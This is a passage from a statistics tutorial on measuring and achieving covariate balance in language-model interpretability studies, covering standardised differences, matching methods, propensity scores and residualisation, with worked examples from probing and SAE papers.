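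Dividing by the post-matching standard deviation can rank two matched samples in the wrong order. The sample above has a gap of 2.2 tokens and a standard deviation of 20, so its standardised difference is 0.11. A second sample with a gap of 2.5 tokens and a standard deviation of 26 has a standardised difference of 0.10, so it looks better balanced although its groups are further apart in length. If each extra token lowers accuracy by the same amount, the second sample also has the larger spurious accuracy gap. Dividing both token gaps by 27.2 instead gives 0.08 and 0.09, which ranks the samples correctly.

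Several published studies follow this rule. *Potential outcome approach to causal inference in assessing the short term impact* (2016), a study of air pollution and deaths, gives separate formulas for before and after matching, with the same denominator in both. *Pre-analysis protocol for an observational study on the effects of adolescent sports* (2022) specifies the pre-matching standard deviation in its analysis plan, which rules out choosing a denominator because it makes the groups meet the balance threshold.

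A fixed denominator can make the remaining imbalance look too small when the original data contain extreme values. If a few very long prompts had raised the high group's standard deviation from 30 to 150, the denominator would be 107 tokens, and even a 10-token gap after matching would give a standardised difference of only 0.09. Taking logarithms of the token counts first largely avoids this.

The researcher also has to choose which standard deviation to divide by. Stuart's formula uses the treated group's. *Assessing Balance* ties the choice to the effect being estimated, with the treated group's standard deviation for the effect on treated units and the pooled one for the average effect over everyone. In the token example, dividing by the high group's standard deviation gives 0.60 and dividing by the low group's gives 0.75. Neither half of a median split is a treated group, so the pooled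 standard deviation is the natural choice there.

### What equal means can hide

Two groups can have the same mean on a variable and still differ greatly in its distribution. Suppose an attention statistic S is high for very short and very long prompts and low for medium-length ones. Let L be log prompt length, standardised and normally distributed, and let S = L². After a median split on S, the low group contains the prompts with L between −0.67 and 0.67, and the high group contains the rest. Both groups have a mean L of zero, so the standardised difference in L is zero. But the variance of L is 1.86 in the high group and 0.14 in the low group, a ratio of about 13.

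If the outcome also depends on whether a prompt is unusually short or long, length will confound the comparison in a way that the standardised difference on L does not detect. The variance ratio, one group's variance divided by the other's, does detect it. The ratio equals 1 when the spreads are the same, and in the first token example it is 900/576 = 1.56.

In Austin's own data, the standardised difference also misses differences in spread, though on a smaller scale. He compared heart-attack patients who received a statin on leaving hospital with patients who did not, after matching them on the propensity score (the estimated probability of receiving the treatment, given their measured characteristics). All 24 standardised differences were at most 0.030. Yet six of the 11 continuous variables had variance ratios outside 0.92 to 1.08, the range he took as a rough guide to chance variation,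 including blood sodium at 0.77. When he let the propensity model fit curves for six variables and matched again, ten of the 11 ratios lay between 0.93 and 1.03. Matching can even make the groups' spreads less alike while it brings their means closer. In *Measuring the burden of nosocomial infection in cancer patients*, the standardised difference in age shrank from 0.41 to −0.07, but the variance ratio moved from 1.17 to 1.29.

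The standardised difference of the squared variable also compares spreads, and for L² in the constructed case it is 1.52. The variable should first be centred by subtracting its overall mean. Suppose both groups have a mean of 75 tokens, with standard deviations of 30 and 24. If token counts are roughly normal, the standardised difference of the raw squared counts is only 0.08, because the squares of large positive numbers mostly track the numbers themselves. After centring, it is 0.30.

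Pairs of variables need checking too. In another constructed study, half of each group comes from source A and half from source B. In the high group, prompts from A average 90 tokens and those from B average 60. In the low group, these averages are reversed. Both groups have the same mean length and the same mix of sources, but long prompts from A are concentrated in the high group. Multiplying length by a 0/1 indicator for source A reveals the imbalance, because the mean of the product is 45 in the high group and 30 in the low group.

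Austin simulated how such an imbalance affects a result. Treatment assignment and the outcome both depended on two variables and their product, but the treatment had no effect on the outcome. When the matching model left out the product, each variable looked well balanced, with an average standardised difference of 0.04, but the product's was 0.45. The matched groups differed on the outcome by 0.35, about 0.07 of its standard deviation. Adding the product to the model reduced this difference to 0.02. The spurious effect was small in this simulation, partly because the variables explained only 13% of the variation in the outcome.

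Eight continuous nuisance variables have eight squares and 28 pairwise products to check, so some will look unbalanced by chance. It makes sense to concentrate on those that could plausibly affect the outcome.

A distance between whole distributions can detect differences even when nobody has chosen a power or product that would reveal them. One option is the largest vertical gap between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for groups that do not overlap. It is 0.50 when S = L². Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings about Causal Inference*, suggest averaging the gaps between matching quantiles, such as the two medians or the two 90th percentiles, across the whole range. For S = L² this average is 0.95 standard deviations of L. They warn that statistics based on quantiles can be sensitive to small features of the data.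 Neither distance can be negative, so both come out above zero by chance even when the groups are random halves of one dataset.

Researchers should calculate all of these statistics the same way they analyse the outcome, as Stuart recommends. If they weight the prompts or compare them within strata, they should use the same weights or strata to calculate balance.

### When the internal measure stays undivided

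A study without groups has no group means to subtract, so its balance statistic is the correlation r between the internal measure and the nuisance variable. A rank correlation is safer for skewed variables such as raw token counts. For a categorical nuisance variable, the equivalent is the square root of the share of the internal measure's variance that lies between categories. A regression of the internal measure on all the nuisance variables together gives a multiple correlation, which can be high even when each separate correlation is modest.

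Austin reports that a standardised difference of 0.10 between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of 0.05 with the high/low label. The earlier conversion for a median split gave 0.06 because it used the correlation with the measure before it was split.

Like a difference in means, a correlation can miss nonlinear relationships. When S = L², the correlation between S and L is zero, so the researcher should also correlate S with the centred square of L and with products of nuisance variables.

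The correlation also has a version of the denominator problem. In the constructed 1,000 prompts, discarding the outer thirds of S lowers its correlation with length from 0.6 to 0.18, but only because S then varies less. Length still rises by 0.6 for each unit of S, and the outcome Y still rises by the same spurious 0.3. After any trimming, it is better to report the slope of the nuisance variable on the internal measure, with both in standard deviations of the full dataset. Before trimming, that slope equals the correlation.

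### Why not test the difference for significance?

A common alternative is to run a t-test on the nuisance variable and call the groups balanced if p exceeds 0.05. *Covariate Balance Tables and Plots*, the main guide to cobalt, lists p-values among the usual ways of assessing and reporting balance. The trouble is that a p-value depends on sample size as well as on balance. With n units in each group,

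t = standardised difference × √(n/2)

In the constructed token example, the standardised difference of 0.66 gives t = 1.81 with 15 prompts per group. The p-value is about 0.08, so a gap of 18 tokens would pass a t-test at the 5% level. With 5,000 prompts per group, a negligible standardised difference of 0.05 gives t = 2.5 and fails. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) ran into the same large-sample problem when testing whether AI agents on the social network Moltbook act in a shared four-hour rhythm. The test rejected evenly spread timing, although the rhythm's strength was only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

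Imai and colleagues showed the consequences using real data on 428 students at a school with a reform programme and 434 at a comparison school. They deleted comparison students at random, which on average cannot make the schools more alike. As they deleted more, the average t-statistic for the students' earlier maths scores fell from 3.7 to 1.6, which took it from clearly significant to not significant. The difference in means and the distance between quantiles correctly stayed level. A researcher who discards units until the t-test is no longer significant may therefore have shrunk the sample without improving balance.

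They also object in principle to using a t-test to check balance, because it supports an inference from a sample to a population, whereas the confounding in a study comes from the units in the sample. In the constructed example, the spurious gap of 0.48 depends only on the lengths of the 1,000 prompts used. They conclude that a balance statistic should describe the sample and should not change with sample size. The standardised difference meets both conditions. For older papers that report only tests, they suggest that readers treat a small p-value as a reason for concern but not take a large one as reassurance.

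Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, make the same case for language experiments, which use materials similar to those in interpretability studies. An experimenter who compares responses to animate and inanimate nouns wants the two word lists to have similar frequencies. It doesn't matter whether animate nouns in general are more frequent, because participants see only the words on the lists. The frequencies of those words are known exactly, so there is nothing to infer. Sassenhagen and Alday surveyed articles in *Brain & Language* from 2011 to 2013 and found 86 that reported known quantities of this kind. Of these, 58 included significance tests on those quantities, and 47 of the 58 treated a non-significant result as evidence that the lists or groups matched.

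Word lists are often short, which makes such tests easy to pass. If two lists of 20 words are drawn from populations whose mean frequencies differ by half a standard deviation, a t-test at the 5% level misses the difference about two times in three. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching as far as is reasonable, describing the remaining differences with means and standardised differences, and including the nuisance variables in the final statistical model.

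### Question length in a probing study

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) rely on a test of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing using Bloom's Taxonomy*. Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational questions into six levels, from recalling a fact to creating something new. They took 1,128 questions, 188 at each level, and trained linear probes to identify the level from the last-token activations of four open models. Accuracy reached about 90%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

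To rule out question length as an explanation, they tested whether it differed across levels. The test gave p = 0.053, and no pair of levels differed significantly after a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the criterion to allow for the number of comparisons. They conclude that length is approximately balanced and unlikely to drive the probe's performance. The paper does not name the test or report question length at each level. It reports only an overall mean of 12.95 words, with a standard deviation of 5.52 and a range from 3 to 39.

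The p-value implies a rough range for the gap between the longest and shortest levels. If it came from a one-way analysis of variance, the standard test for comparing several means, that gap is between 0.20 and 0.34 standard deviations, depending on how the other levels are spread. If the pairwise comparisons were t-tests, a gap had to exceed about 0.30 to be significant after the correction for 15 pairs, so the largest gap is probably between 0.20 and 0.30, or 1.1 to 1.7 words. That is at least twice the stricter of the two common limits, 0.10.

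The test result also depends on the number of questions. If the means and standard deviations stayed the same, p would be about 0.33 with 100 questions per level and below 0.001 with 400.

Their conclusion about length may still be right. If six samples of 188 questions were drawn at random from a single population, the largest gap between their mean lengths would average about 0.18 standard deviations, so the observed gap is not much bigger than expected by chance. Under the same assumption about the test, level accounts for only about 1% of the variance in length, far too little for mean length to explain 90% accuracy. These are better arguments than p = 0.053, and a table of the six means and standard deviations would have let readers check them directly.

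Wording and source look like more serious nuisance variables than length. A classifier that used only weighted word counts from the question text reached 73%, which the paper acknowledges as a sign that wording reveals much of the label. The questions come from two sources, student queries in computer science courses and an educational question bank, and the paper does not report how each level divides between them. A standardised difference or Cramér's V for source would have been more informative than the test on length.

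### Standardised differences are noisy too

Stuart describes a defence of significance tests for balance by Hansen (2008), who argues that a smaller sample makes an imbalance harder to detect but also makes the outcome analysis less precise, so an imbalance that the test misses is unlikely to produce a significant result by itself. She objects that this treats missing an imbalance and missing an effect as interchangeable errors, when one may be much more serious than the other. Imai and colleagues accept that in a small study the uncertainty of the final estimate may outweigh a slight imbalance. But how small an imbalance must be depends on how strongly the variable affects the outcome, which a cut-off at p = 0.05 does not take into account.

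The standardised difference varies from sample to sample. Its standard deviation is √(2/n) when two independent groups of n units come from the same population. With 100 units per group, 95% of values fall within ±0.28. In Austin's patient data, the corresponding range for haemoglobin was ±0.234 with 100 matched pairs and ±0.166 with 200. Even a randomised experiment can exceed the common limit of 0.1. Young and Dillon (2026) report in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* that when Microsoft switched on a Windows feature for a random set of devices, one characteristic measured beforehand still differed by slightly more than 0.1.

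A standardised difference of 0.15 describes the sampled groups exactly, but with only 100 prompts per group it is weak evidence that the internal measure is related to length in general. The distinction matters in practice because the standard error of the outcome gap already allows for imbalances that arise by chance, but not for those that would persist in a larger sample. Austin was asking the general question of whether a matching model was wrong, so he compared each standardised difference with the range that chance would produce.

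Researchers need a different test to claim that an imbalance is negligible beyond their own sample. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) recommends an equivalence test, which supports the claim only if the data rule out differences larger than a margin fixed in advance. Under this test, a small sample makes the claim harder to support rather than easier. With 500 prompts per group and a standardised difference of 0.08, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.18, so the data do not establish that the difference is below 0.10. Even if the observed difference were zero, establishing this would take about 540 prompts per group.

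Most studies need only report the standardised difference with an interval around it. When the units are tokens from shared prompts, an interval based on the standard error √(2/n) is too narrow, and the researcher should use a cluster bootstrap instead.

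## Matching units on the nuisance variables

When the high and low groups are unbalanced, the researcher can pair or discard units until the groups resemble each other. Because matching doesn't use the outcome, the researcher can try several rules and keep the one that balances best without favouring a particular result. The rules differ in what counts as a close match and in what happens to units without one.

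### Exact and binned matching

Exact matching pairs each high unit with a low unit that has the same value on every nuisance variable, and drops units without a partner. It works for variables with few possible values, such as source dataset or answer format. It suits tokens best because they are plentiful. In a corpus of a million tokens, a researcher can match on both word and source and still find many pairs. With a thousand prompts, exact matching is usually feasible on only one or two variables. For features, the obvious variables to match on are the SAE and the layer they come from.

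A looser form of matching equalises the groups without forming pairs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used it to compare how language models copy rare and common words. At each character length, the study kept the same number of tokens from each of four frequency bands, limited by the band with the fewest, which left 703 tokens per band. A fifth band, containing the rarest words, had only 97 lowercase tokens, most of them long. Including it would have cut the other four far below 703, so the study analysed it separately, without length matching. In a second task, on subject–verb agreement, only three bands could supply nouns of matching lengths.

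Continuous variables such as log-probability almost never take the same value twice, so the researcher first divides them into bins. Each combination of bins forms a cell. The researcher drops cells that contain only high or only low units, then balances the two groups in each remaining cell by keeping equal numbers from both or by weighting the units. Statisticians call this coarsened exact matching. It works poorly with many variables, because three bins for each of eight variables make 6,561 cells, and many studies have fewer prompts than that.

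Wide bins also leave imbalance within each bin. In the constructed example of 1,000 prompts, splitting the prompts into a long half and a short half and comparing high and low prompts within each half reduced the spurious gap from 0.48 to 0.18. Five equal-sized length groups would reduce it to about 0.06.

Nabi (2026) had trouble with both scarce matches and wide bins in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, which asks whether a single direction in the activations of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, separates maths problems from factual questions. At first the problems came from the benchmark MATH-500 and the questions from PopQA, and a classifier using only the token count could separate them with about 96.5% accuracy. Pairing problems and questions of nearly equal length left 20 examples. A linear probe on the 1,024-dimensional activations can fit almost any labelling of 20 points, and 20 examples are too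 few to hold some out for testing.

Nabi then added two more datasets, which gave a pool of 97,477 examples after removing duplicates, and matched in bins ten tokens wide. This produced 200 examples of each kind, but the length-only classifier still reached 64.75% accuracy, against 50% by chance, with an AUC of 0.66. The AUC is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. If the lengths are roughly normal with equal spread, an AUC of 0.66 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.6, which is a large imbalance in the variable used for matching. Ten tokens may be too wide a bin for short questions. Among those with 20 to 29 tokens, the factual ones could cluster near 20 and the maths ones near 29.

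Vocabulary is a more serious rival explanation than length. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 96%, close to the 99.75% Nabi obtained from activations. Nabi acknowledges this and claims only that the direction separates these particular task groups. Also matching on the word-based classifier's score would reduce the problem, but Nabi points out that it would lose more data.

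### Nearest neighbours and calipers

Nearest-neighbour matching works without bins by taking the high units in some order and pairing each with the closest unmatched low unit. A caliper limits the distance between partners, and the researcher drops any high unit that has no unmatched low unit within that limit. Without a caliper, the method keeps high units even when their matches are poor.

When each high unit is matched in turn to the nearest available low unit, the order can matter. In a constructed example, the high prompts have 50 and 56 tokens and the low prompts have 40 and 55. If the 50-token prompt is matched first, it is paired with the 55-token one, and the 56-token prompt can only be paired with one 16 tokens shorter. A caliper of ten tokens would exclude that second pair. An optimal algorithm, which minimises the total distance over all pairs, would match 50 with 40 and 56 with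 55 and keep both. Alternatively, each low unit can be matched to several high ones. The pairs are then closer, but the comparison may depend heavily on a few low units, and the standard errors must account for the reuse.

Nearest-neighbour matching also needs a sensible scale for distance. A ten-token difference matters much more between prompts of 20 and 30 tokens than between prompts of 500 and 510, so logarithms or ranks are usually better than raw counts. SAE features suit this method well because one SAE can contain thousands of candidate matches, and the main concern is often a single variable, firing frequency.

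However good the algorithm, retention is limited by how much the groups overlap. If the researcher splits a normal internal measure at its median, and it has a correlation r with a normal nuisance variable, then one-to-one matching at equal values can retain at most

1 − (2/π) arcsin(r)

of the units, with the angle in radians. This is 94% for a correlation of 0.1, 81% for 0.3, 59% for 0.6 and 29% for 0.9. In the constructed example, where the correlation with length is 0.6, about 295 of the 500 high prompts can find a low prompt of the same length. With several jointly normal nuisance variables, r is their multiple correlation with the internal measure.

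### The caliper trade-off: dominant features

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* ranks the features of an SAE by dominance, a feature's share of the total activation on each input, averaged over inputs. To score a feature, one language model writes a description of it, and another uses the description to put three text examples in order of activation. The score is the percentage of orderings that are exactly right. The most dominant quarter of features scored lower than the rest, but the two groups also differed in firing frequency by 0.715 standard deviations.

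The study therefore paired each dominant feature with the feature closest to it in firing-frequency rank, chosen from the unused features in the other three quarters of the same SAE. A caliper of 0.05 allowed partners to differ by at most five percentile points. An SAE counted only if it yielded at least ten pairs.

| Caliper | Dominant features retained | Standardised difference in firing frequency | Accuracy gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
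|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 (−2.30 to −0.89) |
| 0.20 (loose) | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 (−2.85 to −1.16) |
| 0.10 | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| 0.05 (strict) | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 (−3.67 to −1.24) |

Each tighter caliper improves the balance but drops more features and widens the interval. The gap stays negative at every caliper, so the paper reasonably concludes that firing frequency alone does not explain the gap.

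The gap may have grown after matching because differences in firing frequency had been offsetting part of it. A feature's dominance is roughly its firing frequency multiplied by its average share of the activation when it fires. Suppose features that fire more often score slightly better, while those that take a larger share when active score worse. These associations partly cancel before matching. Matching on firing frequency leaves the features differing mainly in their share when active, so the comparison shows the full disadvantage of a larger share.

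This can't be the whole explanation if the effect of frequency is linear. Going from no matching to the loose caliper removed 0.55 standard deviations of imbalance and widened the gap by 0.41 points. The strict caliper removed only a further 0.13 standard deviations, which at the same rate should have widened the gap by about 0.1 points, but it widened by 0.45. The strict caliper also discarded many more dominant features, probably the most frequent ones, since these have the fewest possible partners. If the discarded features had a smaller gap than the others, removing them would widen the average gap. Sampling error could also produce the increase, as the intervals overlap heavily.

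To help separate these explanations, the researchers could compare only the dominant features that survive the strict caliper with all the features in the other three quarters, without matching. If the gap is near −2.45, the change in the sample explains the growth, and if it is near −1.59, the adjustment for frequency explains it.

The matching does not control for feature type. The paper warns that dominant features may differ from their partners in syntactic, positional or semantic content. Its analysis of the descriptions suggests that type matters, because descriptions of low-scoring dominant features often mention symbols and XML, while those of high-scoring ones mention conjunctions and articles. The choice of language models matters more than the caliper. On a separate set of six SAEs, the gap ranged from −3.25 to −18.84 points depending on which models wrote the descriptions and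 ordered the examples.

### Several variables at once

With two or more continuous nuisance variables, the researcher needs a single number for how far apart two units are. Mahalanobis distance is the usual choice. If x and y are the lists of nuisance values for two units, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those variables, the distance is

√((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y))

Mahalanobis distance puts the variables on a common scale and accounts for their correlations. For example, if two standardised variables correlate at 0.8, two prompts that differ by one standard deviation on both, in the same direction, are 1.05 apart. If the differences go in opposite directions, which is rarer in such data, the distance is 3.16.

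Mahalanobis distance suits prompts and features with a few continuous nuisance variables. Stuart's review reports that it works well with fewer than about eight variables, and less well when there are many or when they are far from normally distributed. It can also give rare properties too much weight. If 1% of prompts contain code, the standard deviation of that indicator is about 0.10, so a mismatch counts as ten standard deviations. The researcher can match exactly on such a property or leave it out of the distance. A simpler distance is sometimes enough. To choose control features for an intervention, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* added the squared difference in log firing count to the squared difference in the log length of the features' direction vectors.

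The propensity score combines any number of nuisance variables into one number, here a unit's probability of being in the high group given those variables. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) proved in *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies for Causal Effects* that, among units with the same true score, the nuisance variables have the same distribution in both groups. Researchers can therefore match on the score alone. They usually estimate it by logistic regression and match units whose scores, in log-odds, differ by no more than a set caliper.

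Propensity-score matching suits studies with many nuisance variables and enough units to estimate the propensity model. The units in such studies are often prompts. Matching on the score also reveals missing overlap. If one source dataset supplies only high prompts, their estimated scores approach 1 and no low prompt has a similar score. But the estimated score balances the groups only if the propensity model is adequate, as Austin showed in the simulation with the omitted product, so the researcher must still check the balance of the variables themselves.

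### The dispute over propensity scores

King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, object that two units can have the same propensity score and be quite different. Suppose that length and word frequency are independent and each raises a prompt's chance of being in the high group by the same amount. A long prompt with rare words then has the same score as a short prompt with common words, so propensity score matching treats them as a perfect match, whereas Mahalanobis matching would avoid pairing them.

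Over many pairs these differences tend to cancel, but not completely. In this constructed case, the score ignores length minus frequency. With n pairs that match exactly on the score, the standardised difference on this quantity varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/n), which is 0.07 with 400 pairs and 0.20 with 50. Once partners match on the score, tightening the caliper discards pairs more or less at random, and the imbalance grows. King and Nielsen call this a paradox because researchers tighten the caliper to improve balance. They argue that the result then depends more on which regression the researcher fits afterwards, so the researcher can pick a favourable one. They object only to matching on the score, not to its other uses, such as weighting.

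One reply is that discarding more pairs increases imbalance mostly at calipers tighter than those researchers normally use, as Ripollone, Huybrechts and colleagues found in drug-safety data in *Implications of the Propensity Score Matching Paradox in Pharmacoepidemiology* (2018). In a 2017 talk, *Why Propensity Scores Should Be Used for Matching*, Ben Jann responded to an earlier version of the argument and attributed the paradox mainly to one-to-one matching. Methods that compare each unit with a weighted average of all its near neighbours discard much less data and are less affected.

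The added imbalance is also random, so the standard error of the outcome gap already allows for it. The objection is more about lost precision and the freedom to choose a model than about systematic bias. Mahalanobis matching is still the better choice when there are few nuisance variables. With many, the propensity score works if the researcher stops tightening the caliper once balance stops improving. A common compromise is to match exactly on source dataset, set a caliper on the propensity score, and pick the partner with the smallest Mahalanobis distance on the few variables that matter most.

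### Choosing the rule by balance: correctness probes

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, chose a matching rule by the balance it produced. Lu tested whether correctness probes detect that an answer is right or only that the model judges it to be right. Four models answered maths problems and questions about film actors, then judged whether their own answers were correct. Because correctness and self-judgement usually agree, Lu looked for cases where they conflict, which are correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

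Lu estimated a direction for self-judgement and another for correctness from the activations in one subject, then tested both on the conflict cases in the other subject. In all eight tests, the self-judgement direction had a higher AUC for identifying endorsed answers than the correctness direction had for identifying correct ones. The correctness direction did worse than chance every time because it tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected.

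The two kinds of conflict case could differ in length, so Lu matched them on the token count of question plus response. Lu tried several ways of binning token count and kept the one for which token count alone predicted self-judgement with an AUC closest to 0.5. If several tied, Lu chose the one that retained the most responses. Lu did not use the contrast to choose the binning, so the choice could not favour a large contrast.

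| Model | Tested on | Standardised difference before | After | Retention | Contrast before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films | 0.104 | 0.012 | 27.3% | 0.601 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | −1.222 | 0.000 | 36.8% | 0.138 | 0.415 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films | 0.182 | 0.018 | 81.1% | 0.761 | 0.772 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths | −1.079 | −0.075 | 47.4% | 0.334 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | 0.139 | 0.027 | 22.4% | 0.422 | 0.418 |
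| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths | −0.403 | 0.005 | 31.9% | 0.566 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | 0.129 | −0.016 | 55.8% | 0.450 | 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | −0.009 | −0.037 | 17.8% | 0.302 | 0.293 |

The smallest contrast after matching is 0.198, with a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.329, so the finding holds in every test. Two tests had imbalances above one standard deviation. Matching tripled the contrast in one and reduced it by two-fifths in the other. The size of an imbalance therefore does not indicate which way it biases the result.

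Retention is low here mostly because the groups differ in size. On maths, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 1,719 wrong answers but rejected only 168 correct ones. Equal groups can contain at most 336 responses, and the matching retained exactly that many, so it evidently kept every rejected answer. The same is true in four of the other tests. Researchers should therefore report the share of the smaller group that was matched as well as the overall retention. For this model, the two groups' average lengths were almost equal before matching, and discarding 82% of the responses made them slightly less equal. Keeping several endorsed answers for each rejected one would have discarded less data.

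When the larger group has more members than the matching needs, the result also depends on which ones the procedure keeps. Lu repeated the matching with fixed bins, each holding a tenth of the responses. The smallest contrast was again 0.198, but the contrast for Qwen2.5-14B on films rose from 0.418 to 0.488, even though both rules retained 300 responses. The bootstrap treats the matched set as fixed, so its intervals leave out this variation. Repeating the selection many times and averaging the results would reduce it.

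In a separate analysis, Lu kept all the conflict cases and residualised each direction's response scores on token count and mean token log-probability. All eight contrasts stayed positive, from 0.180 to 0.751. The two that had changed most under matching changed the same way again. Llama on maths rose from 0.138 to 0.280, and OLMo on maths fell from 0.334 to 0.180. Both analyses adjust for length, so they aren't independent, but their agreement makes it less likely that discarding responses during matching caused these changes.

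### Whom a matched subset represents

If every high unit is matched, the comparison describes the whole high group. If a caliper removes some high units, the comparison describes only those that resemble low units, and changing the caliper changes the population described. In the study of dominant features, the result from strict matching applies only to the 55.2% of dominant features that have a close counterpart in firing frequency. The unmatched features may be the ones that matter most to users of the SAE.

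Other steps can narrow the population before matching starts. Lu collected 16,700 maths problems, removed those that a small model solved on all eight attempts or answered at the greatest length, and kept 5,549. OLMo-3-7B gave both a right and a wrong answer to 1,584 of these, and confidently judged both answers for 362. Those 362 problems contained 325 conflict cases, of which matching kept 154. Lu therefore presents the results as findings about a diagnostic subset, not about the model's ordinary output.

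Matching can also create groups that are unrepresentative of natural text. Rare words are typically longer than common ones and more often capitalised, but the words in the frequency bands of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are matched on length and have no capitals. The paper limits its conclusions to controlled variation in frequency and does not extend them to the other features that accompany rarity in natural text.

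The simplest way to show what the matched units represent is to describe them beside the full set. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* matched pairs of features that write nearly the same direction with pairs that do not, based on how often the features fire. Among pairs that write nearly the same direction, the two features fired at largely separate positions in 21.5% of all eligible pairs and 21.6% of the matched ones. The shares of three other overlap patterns differed by at most 2.5 percentage points, so matching barely changed the mix.

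The internal measure belongs in this description too, because matching often brings the groups closer together on it. In the constructed example, the high and low groups are 1.60 standard deviations apart on the internal measure before matching and about 1.3 apart after exact matching on length. We would therefore expect a smaller gap in the outcome even if length had no effect on it.

### Regression to the mean

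Matching on a noisy measurement of a nuisance variable leaves part of the true imbalance. Suppose the true difficulty of questions averages 0.5 in the high group and −0.5 in the low group, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The researcher has only an estimate of difficulty, equal to the true value plus independent noise with variance 0.5.

A high question and a low question that both have an estimated difficulty of 0 still differ in expected true difficulty. Within each group, true difficulty accounts for 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of the variance in the estimate. The best guess for a question's true difficulty therefore lies two-thirds of the way from its group's mean to its estimate, which is 0.17 for the high question and −0.17 for the low one. Each matched pair has an expected gap of 0.33 in true difficulty, a third of the original imbalance, although the balance table shows a standardised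 difference of zero. A tighter caliper does not help, because the matched questions already have the same estimate.

Campbell and Erlebacher described this problem in 1970 in evaluations of preschool programmes. When researchers match disadvantaged children with children from a better-off population on a noisy measure, each group's later test scores move back towards the average of its own population, and a programme with no effect can look harmful.

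Estimates of difficulty and of rare features' firing frequency contain this noise, but token count, position and source dataset do not. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire about ten times in a sample of 100,000 tokens, give or take three. The researcher can detect the problem by measuring the variable twice, matching on one measurement and checking balance on the other. For difficulty, the two estimates could come from separate sets of models. In the constructed study, the second estimate would show a gap of 0.33 that doesn't appear in the first.

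## Residualising on the nuisance variables

Residualisation subtracts from a variable the part that the nuisance variables predict. It keeps every unit, whereas matching discards units that have no close partner. In the constructed example of 1,000 prompts, the internal measure S rises by 0.6 for each standard deviation of log length L, so its predicted value is 0.6L and its residual is S − 0.6L. A prompt with S = 1 and a log length one standard deviation above average has a residual of 0.4.

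### Three procedures with similar names

Researchers combine residuals with groups or matching in different ways, and a phrase such as "residualised matching" could refer to several of them.

In a residual split, the researcher residualises the internal measure and then forms the high and low groups from the residuals. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to choose training problems, and *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to divide benchmark questions.

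In regression after matching, the researcher matches the original high and low groups and then adjusts the outcome for the nuisance differences that remain. *Rebar* (2015) uses "residualization" for a version that fits a model of the outcome to the units that matching left out, then subtracts the model's prediction from each matched unit's outcome. *Double-adjustment in propensity score matching analysis* uses "double-adjustment" for entering the unbalanced variables in a regression on the matched units. Athey, Imbens and Wager (2018), in *Approximate Residual Balancing*, instead fit the outcome regression first and then weight its residuals so that the groups balance.

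In a partial regression, the researcher residualises both the internal measure and the outcome, then relates the two sets of residuals without forming groups. *Hypothesis testing at the extremes* (2014) proposes this for screening large numbers of variables, under the same name, "residualization". Researchers should therefore state which variable they residualised, and whether they did so before or after forming groups.

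### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

Partial regression rests on a result known as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Suppose a researcher fits this equation by least squares, and b is the slope of interest:

Y = a + bS + cL + e

According to the theorem, the researcher gets the same b by removing L from both Y and S and regressing one residual on the other.

Write S̃ for the residual of S on L, and Ỹ for the residual of Y on L. Least squares makes the error e uncorrelated with S and L, and therefore with S̃, which is a combination of the two. It also makes S̃ uncorrelated with L. If we take the covariance of each side of the equation with S̃, the terms in a, L and e all vanish:

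cov(Y, S̃) = b cov(S, S̃) = b var(S̃)

The second step holds because S and S̃ differ only by a constant and a multiple of L. The same is true of Y and Ỹ, so Ỹ can replace Y on the left, which gives

b = cov(Ỹ, S̃) / var(S̃)

In the constructed example, S̃ is 0.8u and Ỹ is 0.87v. Since u and v are independent, b is zero, which is correct.

The derivation also shows what happens when the researcher residualises only one of the two variables. Residualising only S gives the same b, although the variation in Y due to length stays in the data as noise. Residualising only Y gives a different slope, cov(Ỹ, S) / var(S). Its numerator is still b var(S̃), but its denominator is the full variance of S. If r is the correlation between S and L, then var(S̃) is (1 − r²) var(S), and therefore

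slope after residualising only the outcome = b(1 − r²)

Suppose instead that S raises Y by 0.5 at fixed length. Residualising only Y gives a slope of 0.32 when r is 0.6, and 0.095 when r is 0.9. The estimate shrinks because L and S are correlated, so regressing Y on L alone attributes part of the effect of S to length. When S has no effect, the slope is correctly zero. This mistake therefore hides real relations but does not create false ones, provided the regression has the right form.

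*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* residualised its outcome, the symptoms, on word count and lexical diversity. Attention and feed-forward damage then differed by 2.52 percentage points (p = 0.0148), compared with 3.25 after length matching. Some of the drop may come from the shrinkage just described, because the type of damage also affects how much a model writes.

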